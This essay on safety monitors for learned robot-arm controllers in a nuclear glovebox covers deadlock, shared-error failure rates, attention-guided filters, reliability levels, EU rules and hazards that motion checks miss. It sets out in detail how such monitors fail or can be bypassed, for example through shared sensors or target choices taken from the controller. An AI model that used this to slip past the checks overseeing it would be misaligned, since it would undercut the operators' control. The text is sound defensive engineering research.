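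The two regulators also mention a "safe or slow mode" for AI that leaves its permitted range. Slowing down reduces the force of a collision, but it can make other hazards worse. A sample that starts with 8 millimetres of contact and slides half a millimetre a second stays in the gripper if lifting and placing it takes ten seconds, because it slides only 5 millimetres. At half speed the move takes twenty seconds, so the sample slides 10 millimetres and slips out.

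Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's actions with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuators. Random tests will find common mistakes but can miss short, dangerous moments. If the fingers take 0.2 seconds to close in a 40-second task, only about one test in 200 will interrupt them as they close. Adding tests aimed at the moments of contact and release would be sensible.

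### Deadlock

A monitor can also keep the arm safe by refusing every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues note that a decision module that rejects every new series still meets their definition of a correct one. They therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if the machine can always recover from that controller's commands, the fallback controller finds a safe series whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe series. A real system is unlikely to meet all three conditions perfectly, so it will probably refuse some safe motions.

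The arm is in deadlock when refusals leave it no way to make progress. A learned controller can easily cause this because it responds to camera images. If the arm stops in front of a post, the next image looks almost the same as the last, so the controller is likely to propose the same motion again.

A safety filter can hide the problem from a monitor that only counts refused motions. Under the rule *v* ≤ 2*h*, an arm that heads straight for an obstacle slows down but never quite stops, and after two seconds it is still moving through the last 2 millimetres. The filter doesn't steer the arm around the obstacle because it picks the allowed motion nearest to the controller's command, and that command has no sideways component.

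If the sub-movement's contract includes a time limit, the decision tree can try another approach or call the operator when the limit expires. The right limit depends on the obstacle. In Thumm and Althoff's experiment, waiting a little longer might have been enough whenever the person was about to walk away, but waiting doesn't help if the obstacle is fixed, such as a post.

### Why the main controller still matters

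Hobbs and colleagues say that monitors are meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, but that the main controller must still merit some confidence. The same tutorial explains that a properly assured monitor guarantees safety whatever the main controller proposes, but that guarantee holds only within the model. On a real arm, each refusal tests the model, the brakes and the fallback controller again, and a poor controller causes many more refusals than a good one.

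In the bound from the six premises, *r* is the probability that some refusal during a task ends badly. If one refusal in 10,000 ends badly, *r* is 0.01% for a controller that causes one refusal per task, and can be as high as 1% for a controller that causes 100. If the monitor refuses all 10,000 motions in a task, the limit on *r* reaches 100%, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

Designers can restore the bound by limiting the number of refusals. If the system locks the learned controller out after the fifth refusal and waits for the operator, *r* is at most 5 × 0.0001, or 0.05%, however bad the controller is. A poor controller would then spend much of its time locked out.

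## What makes a monitor independent of the learned controller

The fifth premise is that the monitor does not fail together with the learned controller. An independent monitor has its own sensors, processor and power supply, and doesn't contain the same design errors as the controller. Engineers can review the rules of a monitor without machine learning and sometimes prove them correct, but such a monitor isn't necessarily independent.

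A monitor can be non-AI without being independent of the learned controller. Suppose a monitor keeps the gripper at least 50 millimetres from the mounting frame, but gets the frame's position from the same camera as the controller. Its rule is a line of arithmetic that anyone can check, but a fogged lens would hide the frame from both systems.

A different monitor might be a neural network that has its own thermal camera, processor and battery, and stops the arm when it detects a warm hand in one of the gloves. Fog on the controller's lens won't affect it, and it is largely independent of the controller if another company trained it on other data. But nobody can review its weights or prove how it will respond to an unusually thick glove.

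A steel block that keeps the shoulder from turning past 90 degrees has both properties, although its limit can't change from one sub-movement to the next. The gamma detector in ONR's waste example also has both, because a reflection that misleads a camera doesn't change a radiation reading.

### Parts that controller and monitor can share

A camera is the most obvious thing to share, but there are others:

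| Shared part | Example of a fault | Effect | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fog on the lens | The controller plans a path through the frame and the monitor accepts it | A laser scanner, or a measured map of the box |
| Joint sensors | A one-degree error at the shoulder | Both place the tool about 13 mm from its real position | A second sensor on each joint |
| Processor | Overload | The controller repeats an old command and the monitor misses its checks | A separate processor, with a timer that stops the arm if a check is late |
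| Power supply | A drop in voltage | Both restart while the arm is moving | A separate supply, and brakes that engage without power |
| Design data | A drawing that shows the frame 60 mm from its real position | The training simulator and the monitor's map contain the same error | Measurements by a second team |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because two computers with separate sensors can still rely on the same incorrect drawing. People can also be a common cause of failure. Adelard treats AI as part of a wider system that includes staff, data and management. If one team sets the monitor's limits and also judges whether the controller is good enough, any mistake it makes about how heavy a sample can be will affect both.

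The monitor and the controller can't be completely separate because both depend on the same arm and brakes. Where they have to share a part, a simple check on that part can help. ONR and the Environment Agency report that participants in the sandbox's session on inspecting plant structures expected difficulty in training an AI system to recognise a failed camera or light, so they wanted non-AI protection against such failures. In the glovebox, an engineer could fix a black-and-white pattern in the camera's view and have a short program measure its contrast, stopping the arm if fog lowers it. This test would miss a smear on a part of the lens that doesn't cover the pattern.

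### The cost of a shared error

A small overlap can undo most of a monitor's benefit. Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous motion once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous motion in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with the reasons for the controller's errors, harm occurs at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about once in 114 years of continuous work.

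Now let β be the fraction of dangerous proposals that come from a perception error the monitor shares, and assume that the monitor misses all of these. If λ is the rate of dangerous proposals and *m* is the monitor's miss rate for the rest, then

harm per hour = λ × [β + (1 − β) × *m*].

With λ and *m* both at one in 1,000, the result depends heavily on β:

| Shared fraction β | Harm per hour | Average time between harmful events |
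|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 years |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 years |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 years |

When 5% of errors are shared, harm is about fifty times as frequent as when errors are independent. Improving the monitor's rules hardly helps. Even if the monitor missed only one unshared error in a million, the rate of harm would still be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A contrast check that caught 90% of the shared errors would reduce the rate to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

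β is very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 dangerous proposals with no shared errors. If one occurs every 1,000 hours, a single arm would take more than 340 years to produce them. Engineers can provoke dangerous proposals by fogging the lens or dimming the lights, but these tests cover only the faults they think of. The case for a low β therefore has to rest mainly on which parts of the monitor and controller are separate.

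The same problem affects systems in which several AI models vote. ONR and the Environment Agency list voting as a possible source of diversity, along with conventional systems and digital twins (simulated copies that run beside the real machine). In the session on plant structures, participants also mentioned a two-out-of-four vote. If any two of four models can trigger a stop, the system misses a danger only when at least three models miss it. If each model independently misses 1% of dangers, that happens about four times in a million. But if all four models miss the same one in 1,000 dangerous scenes, perhaps because they learned from similar images, the system misses at least one in 1,000, about 250 times as many. A conventional sensor that measures something else would probably add more protection than a fifth model.

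### A filter guided by the controller's own attention

A filter can have fixed rules and still depend on the model it is supposed to check. The filter needs to know which object is the target, because an arm kept away from every object could never grasp anything. Some designers use a separate vision-language model to identify the target, but it is slow, so they usually run it only once, at the start of a task. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the target using the VLA itself.

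A VLA divides each camera image into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should have in choosing the next motion. These weights are known as attention, and an attention head is a part of the model that calculates one set of them. Park and colleagues recorded every head of a VLA called π0.5 during four trial runs. They then picked the head that gave the most weight to the object the arm was meant to approach. Their filter works as follows:

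1. At the start, a separate neural network outlines every movable object, and the filter encloses each object in an ellipsoid.
2. At every step, the filter updates the positions of these ellipsoids from new images.
3. It adds up the attention on each object over the last few images and divides by the object's area in the image, so that a large object doesn't win because of its size.
4. If one object leads by a clear margin, the filter takes it as the target and removes it from the list of obstacles. Otherwise, every object stays on the list.
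5. A control barrier function keeps the gripper clear of the obstacles. If no allowed motion exists, the arm stops.

The method does not require retraining the VLA, and reading the attention takes less than a millisecond. The complete filter takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available, so some steps may well exceed the limit.

Park and colleagues tested the filter on four groups of simulated tasks. They compared it with the unfiltered VLA and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups, these shares of episodes included a collision:

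| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Stationary, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, the attention-guided filter also raised the share of tasks completed without a collision to about 56%, from about 26% with the fixed-position filter. Much of this large improvement probably comes from updating the positions, which the fixed-position filter never did. Park and colleagues did not test a filter that updated the positions but got its target from another source, so the collision figures don't show how often the attention head picked the wrong object. The attention-guided filter protects only the gripper, and they call its central condition a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

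The last step of this filter is fixed geometry, which engineers can review, but its list of obstacles depends on the VLA. If the VLA mistakes a capsule of radioactive powder for a metal pellet, its attention goes to the capsule, and the filter removes the capsule from the obstacles and lets the arm approach it. The filter can stop the arm from hitting a bottle on the way to the right object, but offers little protection when the VLA has chosen the wrong object.

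In 80 episodes of longer tasks, Park and colleagues also found that the attention head tended to focus more strongly on the correct object early in successful runs than in failed ones. A randomly chosen successful episode had stronger focus than a randomly chosen failed one about 89% of the time. They suggest that a better VLA could therefore improve the filter without extra training. The finding is also a warning for the fifth premise, because it suggests that a worse VLA would give the filter worse information, and the arm most needs protection when the VLA is performing badly.

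Step 4 limits this danger when attention is scattered, since every object then counts as an obstacle, but not when attention is concentrated on the wrong object. A safer version could remove an object from the list only if a separate check identified the same target. A separate vision-language model could do this check without sharing the VLA's weights, but developers build VLAs by extending vision-language models, so the two might still share training data and some of the resulting errors.

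### Reliability levels and the missing number for AI

Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machines, uses performance levels (PLs). For functions in frequent or constant use, the levels correspond roughly as follows:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
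|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3, but machines rarely need it. At the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, a function fails dangerously about once in 1,100 years of continuous use.

The dangerous failure rate applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. If a laser scanner fails dangerously at 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the monitor's processor at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes at 3 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the range for SIL 3. If the designer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network whose failure rate is unknown, nobody can calculate the total. A low rate isn't enough by itself, because the standards also set requirements for how engineers design and check the function.

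Hourly failure rates suit the glovebox design well. If the controller is always wrong, harm follows soon after the monitor fails, so the monitor's failure rate is roughly the rate of harm. But these rates mainly describe faulty hardware, such as a relay that sticks. A camera can record a reflection where the frame should be without having a faulty part. A monitor with hardware good enough for SIL 3 could therefore still share 5% of the controller's dangerous errors.

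Engineers can't establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour by testing a finished system, because it would have to run for about 30 million hours without a failure. Instead, they calculate the rate from what they know about each relay, sensor and circuit. A neural network running on perfect hardware can still make errors, and no catalogue gives the failure rate of a set of trained weights.

The sandbox participants concluded that they could not currently put a numerical claim on the glovebox's AI component. ONR and the Environment Agency add that this was consistent with earlier failed attempts to give AI a SIL. The participants also felt that reliability numbers for AI could "drive the wrong behaviours". The report doesn't specify these behaviours, but the calculation with β suggests one. A designer who has a figure of one in 1,000 for the controller and another for the monitor will be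 tempted to multiply them, which is only valid if the errors are independent.

The two regulators recommend assuming that the AI fails with probability 1. This assumption removes this temptation but doesn't make the monitor independent, so the designer still needs to estimate β.

The participants suggested that a robot's record in industrial use might support numerical claims of lower reliability. For example, if 100 identical arms each worked 5,000 hours a year for six years without a dangerous failure, the operator could claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, for that version of the software under similar conditions. ONR and the Environment Agency also recommend judging success by whether the whole system meets its requirements, rather than by the reliability of the AI alone.

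### Standards and law for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, or use AI to help design safety functions. The glovebox monitor is an example of the second use. TR 5469 also describes architectures for systems that use AI, including redundancy, diversity, and a supervision function with constraints that keep the system within safe limits. It is a technical report, so it gives information and guidance but sets no requirements.

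Committees are developing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1, which will contain requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series also covers conventional safety functions around AI, so it could eventually give designers of non-AI monitors a more detailed standard to follow.

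A new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January), according to a table from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the Regulation's high-risk list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The certification company Nemko says in *EU Machinery Regulation* that if AI performs a safety function in a machine, the maker can't certify the machine alone and needs an independent assessment body. Nemko's summary is broader than the quoted wording, since a network that never changes after training isn't obviously "self-evolving".

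A monitor with fixed rules doesn't belong in this category. But anyone who can change a monitor's limits can defeat it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the Regulation requires protection against intentional corruption of safety-critical software and data.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation could therefore apply without them for more than 18 months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, objects to this gap. The law lets manufacturers use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections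 that the law doesn't guarantee.

The Omnibus also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers AI with a safety function and AI whose failure would endanger people. A learned controller has no safety function, but its failure could injure someone if nothing else stopped the arm. It is unclear from the wording whether a controller with a good monitor still meets this definition. The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply in Great Britain, where Sellafield is, but manufacturers that sell robot arms in the EU will have to follow it.

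### Whether learned perception belongs in the safety layer

Some companies want to use AI for the safety function itself. NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, claims that traditional safety systems no longer work as robots leave their cages and enter less structured spaces, and that AI-driven safety is the key. The problem is real, because a simple laser scanner can measure the distance to an object but can't tell whether the object is a person. That is fine in a fenced cell, where a robot can stop for anything that enters, but a robot that stopped for every box in a crowded warehouse aisle would get little done.

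NVIDIA names Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, as a partner that is building NVIDIA hardware and software into its human-detection system. *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, an article in the trade publication Supply & Demand Chain Executive, presents human-detection models as the major trend in the next generation of warehouse safety. It also warns that conventional safety hardware that works on a dry factory floor often fails in a refrigerated plant.

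According to NVIDIA, its robot computer has a safety section that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. The company describes this section as capable of SIL 3. If these claims are correct, the design addresses several of the shared parts in the table above. But the rating concerns the hardware, and it doesn't establish how often a neural network fails to recognise a worker crouching behind a cart. NVIDIA also reports that it leads work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, so it is helping to write the rules for its own products, though companies often provide experts for standards committees.

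EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), a contributed article, accepts AI for navigation and routing but not for deciding whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. Its main reason is that nobody fully understands how an AI system will behave in every situation, so the system has no true fail-safe. A chatbot's invented answer is an inconvenience, but a similar error by the AI controlling a 3,000-pound vehicle could injure someone. It therefore argues that the safety layer should use verifiable logic to monitor distances, speeds and sensor thresholds, without relying on the navigation model's interpretation of the scene.

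This reasoning is convincing where simple measurements are enough, but it doesn't solve the problem of the crowded aisle. The safety of adding a learned detector depends largely on whether it can only add restrictions or can also remove them. Suppose a laser scanner stops an arm when anything comes within 0.7 metres, and a neural network slows the arm when it recognises a person 3 metres away. If the network misses the person, the scanner still stops the arm. Because the network can only add restrictions, its mistakes can cause unnecessary delays but can't remove the scanner's protection.

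The risk is very different if the network can cancel the scanner's stop because it has classified the object as a box. If it mistakes one person in 1,000 for a box and 20 people a day come near the arm, it will remove the protection about five times in a year of 250 working days. But the robot would need this permission to keep working among boxes, so a network that can only add restrictions doesn't provide everything NVIDIA's customers want. The attention-guided filter grants the same kind of permission when it removes an object from its list of obstacles.

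A monitor for a robot arm in a glovebox needs little learned perception. The fixtures don't move and the operator can switch the arm off during maintenance, so joint sensors and a measured map can cover most of what the monitor has to check. Learned perception would mainly help identify which object the arm may touch, and a mistake there could cause the monitor to allow contact it should block.

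## Hazards that a check on motion cannot see

The sixth premise is that the checks cover the hazards that matter. In the bound on the risk, *u* is the probability of harm from a hazard that the checks do not cover, and even a perfect monitor does not lower it. For example, an arm can cut open a capsule of radioactive powder while staying clear of every wall and within every limit.

Such hazards come in four kinds:

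| Kind of hazard | What the monitor accepts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A well-executed cut | The object is a capsule, not a solid pellet |
| Relation | A metal tool passing close to each terminal of a battery | The tool touches both terminals at once and shorts the battery |
| Accumulation | 500 cuts, each within its limits | The dust from all of them clogs the box's filter |
| Contact | A slow approach and a normal grip | The object is a thin glass vial, and it breaks |

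### The right motion with the wrong object

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same motions, but only one task in each pair is safe. For example, the arm pushes an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks alone and then tested them on both kinds. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones.

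The same happened on a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for other dangers. Over five groups of tasks, with 100 trials of each instruction, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the group about handing things to a baby, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the unsafe ones. A monitor that compares motions with physical limits can't distinguish the safe tasks from the unsafe ones, because their motions match.

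A controller may complete few unsafe tasks because it lacks the skill to finish them, not because it avoids the danger. In simulation, one vision-language-action (VLA) model completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%.

Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of training examples in which the arm approaches an unsafe task and then turns back. On the real arm, this cut unsafe completions from 39.6% to 0.4% (two in 500 trials) without reducing success on the safe tasks. But the bound is supposed to hold however bad the learned controller is, so it can't depend on better training. In simulation, the remaining failures were also concentrated in pairs that look alike, as pellets and capsules do.

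A separate vision-language model can also check each task for hazards before the arm starts it. In a test by Chen and colleagues, one such model flagged every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a valuable object. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements on a larger scale in *GuardianBench*. They made 1,512 images of household scenes and wrote one safe and one dangerous instruction for each. For example, lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it next to the curtains could start a fire. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions correctly for 24.1% of the scenes. Tossing a coin for each instruction would get both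 right for 25% of the scenes, although it would also block half of the safe tasks. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better, but these results give little reason to rely on such a judge in a safety case.

### Two terminals that are dangerous only together

The two terminals of a charged battery are at different voltages, so a metal object that bridges them lets a large current flow, which can cause burns or a fire. An object that touches only one terminal is usually harmless. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies how a filter around a VLA could prevent these short circuits.

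In Cao and colleagues' simulation, the VLA carried an object past a battery module with two exposed terminals. The filter treated the object as a conductor. The researchers counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once. A real short circuit would normally require contact, so their count includes many near misses.

The filter predicted where the object would be over the next three control steps. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its distances from the terminals and ρ is the filter's margin, the three rules they compared were:

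- **Both terminals:** refuse the motion if *d*₁ ≤ ρ and *d*₂ ≤ ρ.
- **Either terminal:** refuse it if *d*₁ ≤ ρ or *d*₂ ≤ ρ.
- **Combined:** refuse it if the object comes within a larger margin of both terminals or a smaller margin of either one.

The both-terminals rule describes the hazard exactly, while the either-terminal rule also forbids harmless motions near a single terminal. One would expect the exact rule to let the arm do more work for the same safety, but it made almost no difference. In the main set-up, with the terminals 50 millimetres apart and 192 runs for most versions, the VLA without a filter completed 44.8% of its tasks and caused a hazard in 26.9% of runs. When the filter answered a refusal by moving the object away, the rules gave these results:

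| Rule | Margin | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terminals | 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Either terminal | 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Combined | 20 mm for both, 10 mm for either | 43.2% | 1.0% |

The margin mattered much more than the rule. When each rule has a suitable margin, the both-terminals rule and the either-terminal rule stop mostly the same runs, because an object on its way to both terminals has to approach one of them first. Comparing the rules at the same margin is misleading, because that margin restricts the arm much less under the both-terminals rule. With a margin of 5 millimetres, the hazard rate was 31.2% for the both-terminals rule and 8.0% for the either-terminal rule.

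The either-terminal rule had a low hazard rate, but it does not prevent every hazard. With a 10-millimetre margin, it allows an object to be 15 millimetres from both terminals, which counts as a hazard. The low rate depends partly on where this VLA tends to move.

What the filter did after a refusal had the largest effect. With the both-terminals rule and a 20-millimetre margin, Cao and colleagues compared four responses:

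| Response to a refused motion | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Motions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the arm's position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Approximate the nearest allowed motion | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Try a fixed list of alternatives, starting with the closest | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still reduced the number of completed tasks by about two thirds and was no safer than retreating. The high share of refused motions suggests a deadlock. The two responses that stayed close to the VLA's command preserved more of its work but left the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it easily caused another hazard.

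This is a warning for designers who want a safety filter to change each motion as little as possible. However, Cao and colleagues chose the margins in tests that used retreat. By their reasoning about the rules, each response should also have a margin suited to it, and a small correction might do better with a wider one.

Retreating also outperformed the other three responses with a second VLA, which carried a bowl. Under the either-terminal rule, it reduced the hazard rate from 9.4% to 6.2%, while the others left it unchanged. In a test with a new battery position in every run, the combined rule with retreat lowered the hazard rate from 11.5% to 0.5%, but it also lowered the task completion rate from 75.5% to 70.3%.

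These rates don't indicate how often a recycling robot would cause a short circuit. With the terminals at bench height, the VLA carried its load safely above them, so Cao and colleagues raised them into its path. They also gave the filter exact positions from the simulator, which a real system would have to measure. The study does show that a monitor with fixed rules can handle a relational hazard once somebody has described it. Waiting for contact would not have worked. In another set-up, two thirds of the hazards involved no contact, and a monitor that reacted to contact refused 9.7% of motions without reducing the hazard rate.

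Nuclear material poses a similar problem. Two containers of fissile material can be safe separately but start a chain reaction when they are close together. Materials such as water and plastic can make a reaction more likely because they slow neutrons. ONR and the Environment Agency record that participants in the sandbox asked whether a robot might introduce such a material. A monitor that tracks only the positions of the arm and the walls could not detect this.

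### Dust and heat over many steps

A monitor that checks each motion separately can miss harm that builds up. Suppose each cut releases 10 milligrams of dust and the glovebox's exhaust filter can hold 5 grams. At 20 cuts a day, the filter is full after 25 days, even though every cut was within the monitor's limits. Heat can build up much faster. If each saw stroke leaves the sample 2 degrees warmer, even after cooling between strokes, 60 strokes in a minute warm it by 120 degrees.

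A fixed rule can keep a running total of the dust, adding 10 milligrams for each cut and blocking the 501st until someone has changed the filter. But if a blunt blade doubles the dust from each cut, the filter is full after 250 cuts, when the recorded total is only 2.5 grams. The monitor therefore needs to measure the dust itself, or the sample's temperature.

Simulators can keep such totals too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called OopsieVerse that converts forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids into damage. It gives each object a health score from 0 to 100, and a run counts as safe only if every score stays above 95.

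### Too much force on a permitted path

Fan and colleagues' own test uses the worst moment of a run instead of the total. They recorded 24 VLAs on existing simulated tasks and checked whether each run broke limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object, and 5 millimetres of movement for nearby objects.

Fifteen VLAs completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit, depending on the VLA. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate. They also ran a small trial on a real arm, checking only two kinds of limit, and 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

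The tests didn't include a monitor, so they don't show that one would have failed. A monitor could enforce many of the same limits, including the one on tilt, but force limits are harder to enforce. When a tabletop run broke a force limit, the force typically stayed too high for only one control step, with little warning in the steps before. The monitor therefore has to limit the arm's speed and stiffness before contact, as with an impact on a person, and this slows the work.

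It also needs the right limit for each object. The 200-newton ceiling comes from ISO/TS 15066, which concerns contact with people, and many objects break at much lower forces. In the example of the four joined contracts, the grasp must press with at least 10 newtons, so it would break a glass vial that can't withstand 8 newtons, even while satisfying its contract. To prevent this, the system must recognise the vial and use a lower limit, which makes this a hazard of meaning as well as of contact.

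Limits can also be too strict for the task. When the VLAs moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run broke at least one limit. A monitor that enforced the same limits might have stopped the arm from ever completing this task.

### Writing more rules

Engineers can add a rule for any hazard they think of, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. A box with 20 objects contains 190 pairs, and each pair could be dangerous in several ways. The objects might react chemically, for instance, or one might be too hot to place on the other.

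In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to write the rules. They gave it the names of the object in the gripper and the objects nearby, and prompted it to identify which of 12 spatial relations would be unsafe. For example, it might output the rule that a cup of water must not be above a laptop. A program would then convert this rule into a forbidden volume over the laptop, and a safety filter would keep the gripper out of it.

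The team tested the filter on a real arm under human control. While the arm carried a cup of water near some books, a filter that only prevented collisions allowed it to break a rule in about 65% of time steps. With the new filter, the arm broke no rules in any test. This shows that the filter enforced the rules the language model had written, but it doesn't show that the list of rules was complete.

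Brunke and colleagues checked the lists separately against more than 50 rules they had prepared. The model found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it wrote were correct. At those rates, a scene that needs 50 rules would get about 83, of which 33 would be unnecessary. The team had also adjusted its questions to the model until the answers were accurate enough on the test set, so the model may do worse elsewhere.

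Unnecessary rules cause false refusals. In the robot navigation tests in *From Words to Safety* (2025), an older language-based filter blocked safe paths because it marked too large an area around a tree as forbidden. But a filter that considered only geometry did very badly on the rules about meaning, so leaving those rules out would not solve the problem.

A language model could suggest rules before the work starts, engineers could correct them, and a non-AI monitor could enforce them. This would suit a glovebox well because the operator controls what enters it. The monitor would still need to identify each object. Brunke and colleagues used learned models for this, so a wrong label could lead to the wrong rules.

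Accident records are another source of rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a benchmark whose scenarios draw on hospital injury reports and limits from safety standards. A glovebox operator could use its own incident reports in the same way, but these would not include accidents that only a robot would cause.

### Filters that take rules in ordinary language

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained to enforce a written rule without an engineer translating it into geometry. The filter receives camera images, the state of the arm and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A learned function estimates how close the arm would come to breaking the rule after a proposed motion, assuming the safest possible motions afterwards. If that is too close, the filter samples other motions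 and uses the acceptable one nearest to the original.

In one simulated task, the arm had to place a block without hitting the objects named in the rule. The filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of the 50 test scenes, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. A version that received the exact positions of all objects also had collisions in 46% of scenes, so poor vision can't fully explain the remaining collisions.

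The researchers then tested how well the filter generalised. They steered the arm towards an object that the rule told it to avoid, first with objects from the filter's training and then with unfamiliar ones:

| Task | Collisions with familiar objects | Collisions with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 26% | 52% |
| Wiping a surface | 38% | 56% |

Results were better on a task that required stacking blocks in the right order. With three blocks, the filter kept the right order in about 80% of runs, even when two of the colours were new. With four blocks, new colours reduced the success rate from 64% to 44%.

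Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the arm will follow the rule. It also handles only the types of rule it was trained on, such as avoiding an object or grasping a particular one. It would probably need new training for a rule like "don't bridge the battery's terminals".

People still had to define each violation. The researchers considered using vision-language models to identify violations, but the best of eleven models recognised only 56.4% of violations in images, so the researchers trained the filter with distances from the simulator instead.

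A filter like this is itself a learned model, so it can't replace the non-AI monitor. It could still be useful between the learned controller and the monitor, as long as the monitor also checks the filter's output.

### Safeguards that need not recognise the hazard

All of these replies require a person or a model to recognise the danger. The sandbox participants also discussed safeguards that limit damage, whatever its cause.

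They considered the key change for autonomous operation to be replacing the glovebox with a containment that withstands every postulated fault force from the arm. Engineers can calculate such forces without knowing why the arm might go wrong. If the arm and its load have a moving mass of 20 kilograms and the motors can't drive them faster than 2 metres a second, a blow carries at most

½ × 20 × 2² = 40 joules.

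A wall that can withstand a 40-joule blow from the sharpest tool in the box will do so whether the cause is a mislabelled object or a faulty sensor. Someone still has to anticipate the forces that could act on the wall, including those from a saw running against it for a minute, which does a different kind of damage from a single blow. But there are far fewer ways for an arm to apply force to a wall than for its task to go wrong.

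The main drawback is that the operator needs a new box. Rubber gloves and windows are weak points, so a stronger containment may have to do without them, and then nobody can reach in to free a jammed tool. The participants noted that the design would need a way to replace components such as cameras. ONR and the Environment Agency also warn that some safeguards could be difficult to add to existing plants. The wall only limits what gets out, so it doesn't prevent a ruined sample or a contaminated interior, and a wall built to withstand blows would not necessarily stop the radiation from a chain reaction.

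A weaker arm also limits the damage inside the box. If the shoulder motor can produce at most 60 newton metres, an arm stretched 0.76 metres from the shoulder can press sideways with about 79 newtons. The same motor can press harder closer to the shoulder, with 240 newtons at 0.25 metres. A fast impact can briefly exceed both figures. The torque limit also restricts useful work, because just holding a 2-kilogram sample at full stretch takes about 15 newton metres. A weak arm doesn't prevent most hazards of meaning, because putting the wrong object under a saw takes little force.

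The participants also mentioned preventing impacts with the containment by design. One way would be to mount the arm where it can't reach the walls, even with its longest tool. This works without any sensors, but the arm could not pick up anything that rolled into a corner.

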